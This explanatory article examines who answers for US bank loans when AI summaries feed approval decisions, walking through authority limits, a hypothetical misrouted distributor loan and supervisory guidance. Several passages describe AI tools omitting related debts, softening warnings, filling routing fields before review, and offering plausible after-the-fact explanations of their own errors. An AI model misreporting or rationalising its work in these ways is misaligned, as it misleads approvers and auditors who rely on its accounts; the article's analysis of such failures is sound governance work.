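# Accountability for AI-influenced lending decisions in US banks

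## How a US bank approves a loan and where AI summaries enter

Accountability for AI-influenced lending decisions concerns who answers for a loan when software wrote part of what the bank's staff read before making it. At a US bank, employees collect and analyse the borrower's papers, and then a person or committee authorised by the board of directors approves or declines the request. Technology companies now promote generative AI (AI that produces text or other content, including the large language models behind chatbots) as a way to condense the loan file into an AI lending summary for these staff and approvers. The summary does not itself approve or decline the loan, but if it omits a debt or misstates a ratio, the wrong person may approve the loan based on inaccurate evidence.

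The most recent official account of the approval process is *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook booklet for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC is the federal agency that supervises national banks and federal savings associations. It issued the booklet on June 25, 2026 and withdrew a 1998 predecessor, according to its bulletin *Credit Risk* (2026). The booklet describes common practice and gives banks wide discretion, so job titles and the order of steps differ from bank to bank.

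### From application to credit memo

Suppose a small manufacturer asks its bank for a loan to buy equipment. The manufacturer's contact is a loan officer, called a relationship manager at some banks. The loan officer gathers financial statements, tax returns and ownership records, along with a valuation of the collateral, which is property the bank can take if the borrower does not pay.

Much of this information comes from the borrower and is unaudited. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, asked banks in 2022 what they evaluate and published the answers in its *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024). For loans of $1 million or $3 million, 93 percent of banks looked at unaudited financial statements in most or all applications, while only 41 percent looked at audited ones that often. The loan officer's assessment was used by 95 percent of banks. The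 FDIC classes this assessment as soft information, which is hard to reduce to a number and less useful out of context. A summary may therefore leave out context that a reader needs to interpret it.

Someone then turns the file into a credit memo, which sets out the loan request, an analysis of it and a recommendation for whoever must approve it. At some banks, an underwriter or the loan officer writes the memo. TCS, an information technology company that advises banks on automating this work, says credit officers spend several hours on each borrower and produce a 15- to 20-page application covering ownership, business model, financial analysis, risk, policy exceptions, pricing and the borrower's related companies.

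A central question in the memo is whether the borrower can repay the loan. The usual measure is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash flow available for debt payments divided by the payments due in the same period. At 1.00, the cash just covers the payments. In a hypothetical OCC example, a medical office building starts the loan with net operating income of 1,858 and debt service of 1,452, a ratio of 1.28. By the third year, a vacancy, higher insurance costs and higher interest rates reduce the ratio to 1.15 (1,716 over 1,488). In a stress test with lower rents and more empty space, the ratio is 0.89, so the building would not earn enough to cover its debt payments.

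Modest changes in the inputs matter because banks set minimums. If the bank's written policy required at least 1.20, for example, the building would pass at 1.28 and fail at 1.15. A loan term or borrower measure outside the written lending policy is a policy exception. Banks sometimes have good reasons to approve a loan with an exception, and the OCC tells examiners not to criticise a loan solely because it has one. But somebody has to notice the exception. The lender then typically records it in the approval document, explains what offsets it, and sends it to a person or committee with the authority to grant it.

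The bank also gives the loan a risk rating, which is a grade for its likelihood of loss. The OCC's *Rating Credit Risk* (2001), a booklet to which the agency still refers examiners, describes some banks where the loan officer assigns the grade and others where a separate credit officer does. Many banks find that grades are more accurate when the two must agree. Loan officers have the most recent information about the borrower, but their incentives often favour making loans over grading them accurately. Credit officers are more detached but may miss things about the relationship that the accounts do not show. The OCC wants banks to use the grade in deciding who may approve the loan.

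### Who may approve

Approval authority is the power the board delegates to a named person or committee to approve credit up to stated limits. In its manual, the Federal Reserve (2020) instructs commercial bank examiners to ask whether the board has adopted written policies that set these limits for committees and individual lending officers. Federal safety and soundness standards provide the legal basis for such lines of authority. The OCC includes changes in terms and exceptions to policy in this authority, so a bank needs someone with sufficient authority for every credit action, meaning any act on a loan such as approving, declining, renewing or repricing it.

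Banks express the limits in dollars or as a percentage of capital, and many arrange them as a ladder. The OCC does not prescribe amounts. The figures in this ladder are invented for a bank of moderate size. A "pass" grade is any rating that is not adverse.

| Who approves | Total exposure | Risk rating | Collateral | Policy exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Up to $250,000 | Pass, except the lowest pass grade | Meets policy | None |
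| Loan officer and senior credit officer together | Up to $1 million | Any pass grade | Meets policy | One, with written justification |
| Management credit committee | Up to $5 million | Any grade | May fall short of policy | Any number, each justified |
| Board credit committee | Above $5 million | Any grade | May fall short of policy | Any number, each justified |

A loan goes to the lowest approval level whose conditions it meets in full, so failing one condition sends it to a higher level. The approval path is the sequence of people or committees that must act before the credit action is valid.

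Total exposure is everything a borrower and its related parties owe or could owe the bank, including undrawn credit lines and a sister company's mortgage. If the manufacturer wants $200,000 and its owner's property company already owes $900,000, the request goes to the management credit committee, even though the new loan by itself is within the loan officer's limit. The OCC's *Lending Limits* (2023), a federal regulation on how much a bank may lend to one borrower, also includes rules for combining related borrowers. A bank's loans to one corporate group generally may not exceed 50 percent of the bank's capital and surplus. Internal approval limits usually start far below that ceiling.

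Survey evidence suggests that approval paths in practice depend on the same facts. When the FDIC asked what adds levels of approval to a small business loan, 80 percent of banks named a larger loan or larger total exposure, 67 percent named weak debt service coverage, and 57 percent named a borrower outside the bank's primary lending area. Most banks (79 percent) need at most one level of approval for a small, simple loan, while 73 percent can require three or more for a large, complicated one. The survey covers only small business lending, so it is a poor guide to large corporate loans.

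Small banks refer loans to higher-level approvers sooner. In the FDIC's survey, 12 percent of small banks let the first-level approver approve a $1 million loan, compared with 32 percent of large banks. A director or the whole board approves some small business loans at 62 percent of small banks and 9 percent of large ones. A decision-maker meets the applicant at 89 percent of small banks and 39 percent of large ones. Approvers who never meet the borrower depend on the paperwork, so an error in the memo is probably more dangerous at a large bank, though the survey did not test this.

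Whether one person or a committee approves a loan also affects who can later answer for the decision. According to the OCC, individual authority makes accountability clear but exposes the bank to the risk that the person lacks the ethics, knowledge or experience for it. Committees share knowledge but can reduce accountability and slow the bank down. The agency recommends neither arrangement. It asks examiners to determine whether the analysis was sufficient for an informed decision and whether the approver had sufficient authority under the bank's own limits. An approver can exceed those limits without anyone acting in bad faith if the memo understated what the borrower owed.

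### Funding and later review

After a loan is approved but before any money is released, credit administration, the back office of the lending business, carries out a pre-closing review. Its staff confirm that the underwriting information and measures such as the debt service coverage ratio are accurate, check the loan against bank policy, and compare the loan documents with the terms the approver set. The employees who then pay out the funds typically do not report to managers in lending. The OCC notes that banks have taken losses that this separation of duties could have prevented. After closing, staff record the loan and its exceptions in the bank's systems, and a further review confirms that the documents are complete, the bank's claim on the collateral is in place, and the data was entered correctly.

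The pre-closing review can catch a wrong number, but it happens after the approver has decided. It works only if the reviewer checks the number against the borrower's own statements, because comparing it with a memo that contains the same error will confirm the error.

The bank reviews a loan throughout its life. Whoever is responsible for the rating should update it when relevant news arrives, and the OCC expects a formal review at least once a year for most credits. Credit risk review staff, who are independent of the loan officers, test ratings and policy compliance and report to senior management and the board. Internal auditors also check samples of loan files. Reviewers and auditors sometimes find exceptions that nobody identified when the bank made the loan. The OCC attributes these misses mostly to errors, miscalculations, breakdowns in the closing reviews or system failures. It isn't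 greatly concerned by a few misses but considers a large number a reason to look for the root cause.

### How consumer lending differs

Credit cards, car loans and similar products go through a much more automated process. Software applies a credit score and fixed rules to each application and sorts it into one of four results: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval or recommended decline. According to the OCC, most unsecured applications are approved or declined automatically. Those with a recommended result generally go to an employee as referrals, and the employee may follow or override the recommendation. Loans with collateral usually get some human review as well. Managers make the most important human decision when they approve the criteria, before any customer applies.

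Business lending had not moved far toward automated approval by 2022. An FDIC survey found that 9 percent of small banks and 46 percent of large ones used a credit-scoring model to automate some small business underwriting, but only 1 percent of large banks would automatically approve a loan of $1 million or more. Excluding credit cards, fewer than one in thirty of all banks used a scoring system to approve any loans automatically, according to the survey's executive summary. These figures are four years old, and the shares may well have risen. Still, a person decides most commercial loans after reading something, which is why the accountability problem in commercial lending is so much about text.

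### Three kinds of AI in a loan file

A scoring model uses data such as payment history to calculate a number, for instance an estimated probability of default. The bank can later check these estimates against borrowers' actual repayment records.

Generative AI writes the summary. A bank can check a score against whether the borrower later defaults, but it has no similar outcome for judging a summary, so it has to check the text against the source documents for errors and omissions.

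Agentic AI takes actions in other systems as well as writing text. It might enter the coverage ratio or total exposure in the loan system, or submit the file to an approver's queue. An error in the text can then carry over into the loan data, and workflow software may route the loan based on that data before anyone reads the text.

Federal regulators also treat scoring models separately. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in April, covers complex quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit-scoring model fits that description. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it doesn't define agentic AI, so each bank must decide when a summarising tool counts as an agent.

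The most detailed accounts of summarising tools come from the companies promoting them. In TCS's version, software converts scanned bank statements, trade certificates and annual reports into text for a language model. The tool may also draw on news coverage, company registries, credit bureaus and analyst reports. It extracts key figures, calculates ratios and writes a short commentary, for example on why the borrower's customers are taking longer to pay. It condenses property appraisals of up to about 100 pages, and can search the bank's credit policies and suggest which loan terms apply. Once the memo is complete, the same technology can summarise strengths, weaknesses and risks for the credit committee.

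AI-generated text can enter at several points, and mistakes are more likely to be caught at some than at others. A credit officer who reviews a figure in a draft memo can still check it against the loan file. A digest for the committee condenses a memo that is already a summary, and some committee members may read little else.

These are descriptions of a product that TCS offers. TCS gives no error rates and no comparison with memos that officers wrote unaided, so the descriptions do not show that the product works. The company warns that output may not always be accurate and that the tools may be unable to draw nuanced inferences from financial statements. It advises banks to prioritize human-in-the-loop uses, in which a person reviews and approves an AI output before the bank relies on it.

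Some practitioners describe a narrower use of AI than the promotional material does. For *Banks are using AI to review loans*, Lugo (2026) spoke to accounting advisers, including Gabe Nachand of Baker Tilly, who said that banks use AI mainly for routine work on loan files, such as refreshing credit scores, updating collateral values and matching terms across documents. These are a few advisers' impressions, and they concern reserves for loan losses, not loan approval. Nachand also distinguished AI that assists the process from AI that estimates the losses. That distinction is harder to maintain in loan approval, because a summary that only assists the approver can still determine what the approver sees.

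### Answering for the tool and answering for the loan

When an AI summary goes into a loan file, the use-case owner is answerable for the AI tool and the approver is separately answerable for the loan. The use-case owner is the named individual responsible for one use of AI in the bank, including whether the tool suits the task, how staff tested it, which documents it receives, and what happens when someone reports an error. The approver must be able to show that the evidence justified the credit and that the decision was within the approver's authority.

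The use-case owner and the approver can't do each other's jobs because they know different things. The owner may know that the tool sometimes misses guarantees without knowing anything about the manufacturer's loan. Even an approver who judges that loan well may have no way to see that the tool is missing guarantees in hundreds of other files.

The board's delegation already establishes the approver's role, but the use-case owner's role is less settled. The consultancy Patomak pointed out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that the April 2026 guidance dropped the term "Model Owner" and left tools outside its scope to each firm's own governance. A bank that wants someone to answer for its summarising tool therefore has to name that person itself. This applies even if the bank buys the tool, because a bank that uses an outside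 company keeps the same responsibility to operate safely and lawfully under interagency guidance that the OCC repeats in its booklet.

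## How an AI summary can change who approves a loan

A hypothetical loan shows how errors in an AI lending summary can change who approves it. The example is based on how approval rules and lending software work, not on observed cases, so it shows that such a mistake is possible but not how often real banks make it.

### A loan that belongs with the committee

Suppose a bank's lending policy contains these rules:

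- Two officers may jointly approve total exposure of up to $3.0 million.
- A senior credit officer approves anything above that.
- Any policy exception goes to the loan committee, whatever the size of the loan.
- The debt service coverage ratio must be at least 1.25, counting only cash flow that the borrower can expect to recur.

A distributor asks this bank for $1.6 million. It already owes the bank $1.1 million, and another company with the same owner owes $0.9 million, so total exposure would be $3.6 million. The distributor's cash flow last year was $620,000, but that includes a one-off insurance payout of $90,000 after a flood. Debt service, including payments on the new loan, is $440,000 a year. Without the insurance money, cash flow is $530,000, or 1.20 times debt service. That is $20,000 a year short of the minimum, so the loan is a policy exception and goes to the committee.

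Now suppose the AI summary leaves out the related company and treats the insurance money as ordinary income. It then shows exposure of $2.7 million and a ratio of 1.41. Two officers have the authority to approve a loan with those figures, and they approve this one.

The two mistakes interact, as the four possible versions of the summary show:

| Related company's debt | Insurance recovery | Exposure shown | Coverage shown | Who gets the loan |
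|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Excluded | $3.6 million | 1.20 | Loan committee (correct) |
| Omitted | Excluded | $2.7 million | 1.20 | Loan committee |
| Included | Counted as income | $3.6 million | 1.41 | Senior credit officer |
| Omitted | Counted as income | $2.7 million | 1.41 | Two officers |

Omitting the related company doesn't by itself change who approves the loan, because the low ratio sends it to the committee anyway. If the summary also counts the insurance money, the same omission moves the loan from the senior credit officer down to two officers. A bank that tested its tool for one mistake at a time could wrongly conclude that the omission was harmless.

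A material error in a summary is one that would change the approval path, the decision or the reasons given for the decision. The omission can therefore be material even when the loan goes to the committee, because the committee might lend to a group owing $2.7 million but not to one owing $3.6 million.

A tired analyst could make both mistakes without AI, and an AI tool might make them less often. Nemalikanti and Tirunellayi (2026), in *What does agentic LOS mean?*, attribute missed exceptions partly to mismatches between credit memos, documents and banking systems, which they say software agents can reduce. Both work for Abrigo, which sells a loan origination system (LOS). Banks would need to measure error rates to know whether AI misroutes more loans than analysts do. But a bank can ask an analyst where the $2.7 million came from, while an AI tool can repeat the same omission in every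 file with a similar ownership structure.

### Four ways a summary acts on the approval path

The simplest way an AI summary can change who approves a loan is by supplying a figure to a routing rule. An employee reads a debt service coverage ratio of 1.41, compares it with the minimum of 1.25 and marks the loan as within policy. Software can make the same comparison. Salesforce's *Approve and Close Loan Applications*, a training page for the company's lending product, describes a rules engine that calculates ratios such as loan-to-value. Banks can set it to create a record automatically when a ratio falls outside the recommended range, and the record then goes to someone for approval. If a bank set up the engine this way for debt service coverage, a ratio of 1.20 would create a record for the distributor's loan. The incorrect ratio of 1.41 would not, so nobody would be prompted to review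 the loan, even though the rule was working as the bank intended.

A summary can also omit a fact that should trigger escalation. This is harder to notice than a wrong figure because the reader has nothing on the page to check. Related debts are especially easy to miss, since there may be no single document linking the borrowers. In a published appeal about the legal lending limit, the OCC (1999) listed the tests for combining loans to different borrowers. One is whether the borrowers are under common control and substantially dependent on each other financially. Another is whether both loans rely on the same source of repayment, with neither borrower having other income that could cover its debts. Calculating total exposure for a bank's own approval limits raises similar questions, which might take an ownership record, two tax returns and some knowledge of who pays whom to answer. A tool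 could summarise each document accurately and still fail to connect them.

The omission matters less if the bank calculates exposure from its own loan records. Oracle's *Managing Commercial Loans*, a software manual, lists reviewing a group's lending exposure and reviewing policy exceptions as separate tasks. If someone has linked the distributor to the related company in such a system, the bank can get the correct $3.6 million regardless of the summary. If not, the loan system will have the same gap as the summary.

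Framing affects the reader's judgement even when every number is right. One summary of the distributor's file might begin, "Coverage of 1.41 comfortably exceeds the policy minimum." Another might begin, "Coverage falls below the minimum without a one-off insurance recovery." Both use figures from the same accounts, but only the second prompts a reader to ask whether the loan needs an exception. The wording matters most where the policy leaves room for judgement, for example by not defining recurring cash flow.

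Experiments outside lending suggest that language models shift the framing of what they summarise. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise product reviews and news interviews. About 22 percent of the summaries differed in sentiment from the source. In the news interviews, between 9 and 13 percent of summaries turned a negative source neutral, while fewer than 1 percent turned a negative source positive. For a lender, the likelier danger is therefore that a summary will soften a warning rather than reverse it. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, and the researchers assumed, but did not test, that a change in sentiment would influence readers.

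A model's own advice can also depend on how its input describes a risk. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared the advice models gave when the same odds were described as a possible gain and as a possible loss. The category of advice changed in 32 percent of 6,644 cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. If a loan officer's notes describe the distributor optimistically, a tool that drafts a recommendation from those notes may well produce an optimistic memo.

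Finally, an AI tool can fill in a field that the workflow system uses to route a loan for approval. nCino's product page, *AI Banking Software Built on 14 Years of Industry Context*, describes a tool that extracts data from borrowers' financial statements and fills in fields in the loan system. The company advertises 99 percent accuracy. If that means 99 percent of fields are correct, a loan file with 200 fields would contain two errors on average, and their effect would depend on which fields were wrong.

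Other vendors describe software that does more than enter data. Nemalikanti and Tirunellayi describe agents that check a loan against policy, update the workflow and escalate problems, while people still make the approvals. In July, Abrigo (2026) announced a similar lending product for release in the third quarter. A sponsored American Banker article, *How single platform, multi-agent, agentic AI will boost efficiency in commercial lending*, describes an AI system that could approve an application itself and move it to the next stage. All of these sources are promotional, so they show what vendors want to sell but don't establish what banks have put into use.

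In the distributor's case, such a tool might enter $2.7 million under total exposure and "none" under policy exceptions. The workflow software would then put the loan in the two officers' queue. If an employee later corrected the summary's text, the loan would stay in that queue unless somebody also corrected the fields.

Using more AI to check the first tool doesn't necessarily help. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes one layer of agents that drafts the credit analysis and another that checks it for completeness, consistency and compliance with policy. A checking agent might notice the insurance recovery if it works from the borrower's accounts, but one that works from the draft would find that 1.41 is above 1.25 and pass it. McKinsey still expects a credit officer to review the draft, and edit it where needed, before it becomes final.

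### The control failures that follow

The most serious failure is approval by someone without authority. The two officers signed for exposure of $3.6 million against a limit of $3.0 million, and they had no authority to grant exceptions of any size. Believing they were within their limits did not give them more authority. The FDIC's *RMS Manual of Examination Policies* (2024) holds the board responsible for lending policies and for supervising how the bank carries them out, and a summary can't change the board's decisions.

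The error also affects the bank's reporting, which counts the distributor's loan as meeting policy because nobody identified the exception. The OCC advises banks to add up their exceptions and report them to the board, since a large number of exceptions can raise risk considerably even when each is well justified. If a tool hides exceptions in many files, the bank's lending will look more cautious to the board than it is.

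A claim has no source if a reader can't trace it to a document in the loan file. Suppose the summary describes the distributor's cash flow as "stable and recurring". The $620,000 is in the accounts, but nothing in the file supports "recurring". A summary could also correctly cite the loan request for $1.6 million and the loan record for $1.1 million, yet give the wrong total exposure because it omits another debt. A reader can use the citations to check the listed debts, but not to confirm that the list is complete.

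Review can also fail when the reviewer has seen only the summary. The second officer might divide 620,000 by 440,000, get 1.41 and sign. That checks the arithmetic, but the summary is internally consistent, so rereading it would not reveal the related company. The policy requires two officers because two people may notice different things. If both rely on the same text, the second review adds little. Whether reviewers catch errors when they have the source documents is a separate empirical question.

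The text may also change after approval, a problem older than generative AI. In an earlier press release, nCino described its credit memos as "living documents" that anyone with permission could edit, with a feature for saving versions. Suppose an employee regenerates the distributor's summary a month after closing, and the new version includes the related company. An auditor who opens the file will see $3.6 million of exposure approved by two officers with a $3.0 million limit, and it will look as if they knowingly exceeded it. If the new version instead dropped a fact that the original contained, the officers would look careless. Saved versions prevent this confusion only if the bank also records which version each officer read.

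Reasons written after the decision create a similar false history if they are presented as the original ones. Suppose a loan reviewer discovers the 1.20 ratio and asks why the bank made an exception. A loan officer, or the AI tool at the officer's request, writes that strong collateral offset the weak coverage. That may be true of the loan, but it can't have been the reason for granting an exception, because nobody knew the loan needed one. The committee could legitimately consider the loan late and record its own reasons under the current date.

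If an employee asked the tool why its summary left out the related company, it would probably produce a plausible answer. That answer would be new text, so the bank would still need the original input and output to find out what had happened. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on how psychological vocabulary distorts the governance of AI agents, calls an agent's explanation of its own behaviour a "post-hoc mirage" and argues that policymakers should rely on records the system captures automatically as the agent acts.

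The last failure is that the tool has no owner. Suppose the loan reviewer reports the missing company and the lending team corrects the distributor's file. The tool might have missed the company because it never receives ownership records stored as scanned attachments. Without a use-case owner, nobody has the job of finding the cause, stopping the tool or searching for other loans with the same gap. McKinsey advises banks to assign an owner for the language model in each business unit and a lead for the agentic system in the IT department. The advice is sensible, but an owner would add little without the authority to suspend the tool.

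### Is the signing officer responsible anyway?

A banker might reply that whoever signs for a loan is responsible for it, however the memo was written. This is a strong argument, because the officers hold authority from the board and can refuse to sign or ask for the full file. Approvers also relied on other people's memos long before AI. If relying on a memo excused them, a bank could rarely hold anyone accountable for a bad loan.

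The reply holds only if the right person signed. The distributor's loan was the committee's to decide, but the committee never saw it. It might have declined the loan, asked the related company for a guarantee, or approved it as a justified exception. Blaming the two officers afterwards doesn't replace the committee's judgement, which the bank's policy required.

The reply also leaves out people who could have prevented the error. The officers could perhaps have opened the ownership record, but other employees chose which documents the tool received and decided that its output should fill in the exposure field. The officers may not have known about those choices.

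*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* takes nearly the opposite position, placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure an AI agent's operating parameters. It favours strict liability so that firms can't escape responsibility by citing the agent's autonomy. This seems to go too far for lending, because an approver can question the borrower's prospects and turn the loan down. Dividing responsibility between the approver and the use-case owner is more reasonable, provided the bank blames the officers only for what they could have discovered about the loan.

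### When the approver becomes a moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on a nearby person who had limited control over what the technology did. This protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

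One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and the operators mistakenly shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Early news coverage blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter and the plant's design had misled the operators. A loan approver with a wrong summary is in a somewhat similar position, because the approver relies on the summary instead of looking at the file.

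Elish considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be, and she doesn't argue that operators are blameless. She studies how the public and the press assign blame, not legal liability, but aviation shows how the two kinds of responsibility can reinforce each other. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even as autopilots took over most of the flying. In Elish's view, control has spread across people and machines while responsibility has stayed where it was. The argument that the signing officer is responsible anyway applies much the same rule to a bank.

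*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a human in the loop can shift responsibility from the technology's provider to its user. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends harmful drugs and a nurse gets the blame for not catching the mistake.

Whether the concept fits a loan approver depends on how much control the approver had. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) draws on two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility: the person's actions must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. The two officers clearly meet the first condition, because the bank wouldn't have released the money without their signatures. It is less clear what they understood, or could have found out with reasonable effort.

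Faas and colleagues also tested how restricted choice affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with an AI system leaving them one, two, four or six selectable actions. When the drone crashed, participants with a single action felt less responsible than those with more. Having four or six actions rather than two made no significant difference. All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The researchers suggest that rejection was a pseudo-choice, since it couldn't save the drone.

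The study's participants were members of the public with seven seconds to act, and it measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. A loan officer has more time, and declining a loan actually prevents the loss. Still, the idea of a pseudo-choice is useful. An officer who may formally reject a summary but can't open the documents behind it lacks the means to choose well.

The crumple zone concept wouldn't fit if the officers had the distributor's full file one click away and time to read it, but skipped the required step of confirming the borrower's related companies. In that case, they had the control that the bank expected them to use. The concept would fit well if they could see only the summary, had forty loans to clear that day, and had heard from management that another team checked the tool's figures, and the bank then disciplined them without changing the tool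 or the workload.

Many real cases would probably fall between these two, and who is to blame can differ for each error in the same loan. An experienced lender who sees cash flow jump from about $530,000 to $620,000 in a year ought to ask why. If the summary showed both years, the officers share the blame for missing the insurance recovery. There was no such clue to the related company, so it would be much less fair to blame the officers for missing it.

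Elish also describes a case that doesn't fit the concept. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians escaped most of the blame, partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An error like the distributor's would probably also surface slowly, in a loan review or after a missed payment, giving the bank time to investigate properly. But an investigation needs the original evidence. If employees have since regenerated the summary and rewritten the reasons, the two signatures may be all that remains of the original decision, and the officers will struggle to show what they were given to read.

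## What bank supervisors expect on authority, records and AI

A bank's obligations for AI summaries in loan files come mainly from older standards on authority and loan records, which apply whether an analyst or a machine wrote the memo. Federal bank supervisors have not issued a binding rule on these summaries, and the newer documents on AI are advisory. The most detailed is a November 2026 framework that the OCC wrote for its own examiners.

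The table ranks the main documents from the most legal force to the least.

| Document | Legal status | If a bank departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lending limits; the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending | Binding law | The bank has broken the law, and its supervisor can require it to correct the violation |
| Safety and soundness standards | Guidelines backed by a federal statute | The supervisor may ask for a plan to comply, and must issue an order if the bank fails to deliver one |
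| Guidance on credit risk review (2020), outside suppliers (2023) and model risk (2026) | Advice to banks | The bank has not broken any law |
| OCC framework on AI (2026) | Reference material for examiners | Nothing follows directly |

### Standards that cover any loan file

The safety and soundness standards date from 1995. National banks follow the OCC's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness* (2023), and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve have counterparts for the banks they supervise. The OCC and the FDIC cited their guidelines as current in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on September 1.

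The agencies ask for an organisational structure with "clear lines of authority and responsibility for monitoring adherence to established policies". They don't set approval limits or prescribe who should hold them. But a bank that meets this standard should be able to name the person responsible for noticing that the distributor's loan in the earlier example should have gone to the committee.

Supervisors expect a bank's loan documentation to enable it to make an informed lending decision, identify the source of repayment and assess whether the borrower can repay on time. Before committing to lend, the bank should consider the borrower's overall financial condition, resources and character, along with any guarantor and the collateral.

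The underwriting standard fits the distributor's case better than the records standard. The bank could argue that its documentation was adequate because the ownership record and the accounts were in the file. But it would struggle to argue that anyone properly considered the distributor's financial condition, because the two officers mistook a one-off insurance payout for regular income and didn't know about the related company. Both standards concern a bank's practices, so one bad file doesn't necessarily breach them, but a tool that makes the same omission in every similar file is closer to a bad practice.

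Under the OCC's *Safety and Soundness Standards* (2023), the agency may ask a bank for a plan to comply if it finds that the bank falls short of the standards. If the bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan on time, or fails in any material respect to carry it out, the OCC must order the bank to correct the deficiency.

The underwriting standard also calls for independent credit review. In 2020 the agencies issued more detailed guidance on these reviews, including reviewers' independence and qualifications. A credit reviewer might be the first person to compare the distributor's summary with the ownership record.

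The 2023 interagency guidance on third parties also matters for a bank that buys its summarising tool. The OCC repeated the guidance in its June 2026 lending booklet and still links to it from the page for its November bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), so it appears to remain in force. It covers planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and termination. The contract may matter most for an AI lending summary, because a bank with no right to the tool's stored inputs and outputs may not be able to find out why a summary left out a company.

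Banks also write their own rules for credit memos. An FDIC examination module lists standards for credit memos among a bank's guidelines on loan documentation. Those standards would be a natural place to state whether a memo may contain AI-generated text and who must check it.

### Why the model risk guidance leaves out the summary

The OCC told banks that the April 2026 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The new guidance replaced guidance from 2011, and the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

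The FDIC worded this slightly differently in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), stating that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. The word "alone" makes it clearer that examiners can still raise a badly managed model as part of a larger problem, such as poor underwriting. OCC examiners probably can too, since the safety and soundness standards still apply to a bank that ignores the guidance.

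The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may also need it if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

The guidance covers models, meaning methods that produce quantitative estimates and are based on statistical, economic or financial theory. This definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI.

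Almost everything that went wrong with the distributor's loan falls outside this definition:

- The AI summary is text instead of a quantitative estimate, and a generative tool wrote it.
- Dividing $620,000 of cash flow by $440,000 of debt service is simple arithmetic.
- Comparing the resulting 1.41 with a minimum of 1.25 is a fixed rule.

A credit score for the distributor, by contrast, would be a model. The bank could validate that score thoroughly and follow the guidance in full without testing the steps that sent the loan to the wrong people.

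The exclusion depends on the technology as well as the output. If a language model proposed a risk rating for the distributor, the tool would be out of scope because it is generative AI, even though the rating might look like a quantitative estimate. A statistical model that proposed the same rating would be in scope.

Banks can still use parts of the guidance voluntarily. Its advice on testing before use, monitoring and vendors' products would apply fairly easily to a summarising tool. Its advice on comparing a model's estimates with actual outcomes would apply less well, because there is no actual outcome to compare a summary with.

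The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asked who should govern the tools that the agencies left out. It proposed that existing functions such as records management, procurement, legal and internal audit update their assumptions. It also challenged banks to name the individual accountable for each AI agent in their critical processes without having to phone anyone to find out. The two proposals should go together, because spreading the work across departments makes it easier for each to assume that another is responsible.

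In April the agencies also promised a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The law firm Goodwin still described it as forthcoming in May, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. Such a request invites public comment and would not in itself change what banks must do.

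### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, when it issued Bulletin 2026-54 on "super intelligence", a term it took from a recent executive order. Here the term covers the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A tool doesn't have to be more capable than a person to qualify, so ordinary summarising tools are included. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI than to other kinds, because the April guidance already covers conventional models.

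The OCC's framework creates no duties for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it even to assess their own AI. Examiners may use it to decide what to review, and should adjust their work to how material each use of AI is. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because it indicates what examiners may ask, and Tolomia (2026) reported that AI already comes up in every routine OCC and Federal Reserve examination.

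The OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes each one. The framework sets no requirements, and nearly every suggestion uses the verb "may".

To define a tool's purpose, a bank may document what the tool should and should not do, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before using the tool and again after a material change. It would help the distributor's bank to know whether anyone had approved the tool to fill in the exposure field, or only to write text. If a bank approved a drafting tool and an employee later connected it to the loan system, the written purpose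 would show that the use had changed.

The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output before use, from a human on the loop, who actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The distributor's loan had no human in the loop for the routing decision, because the workflow software used the tool's figure of $2.7 million to choose two officers before anyone had reviewed the figure. Those officers then read the summary and signed, which may have put a human in the loop for the lending decision.

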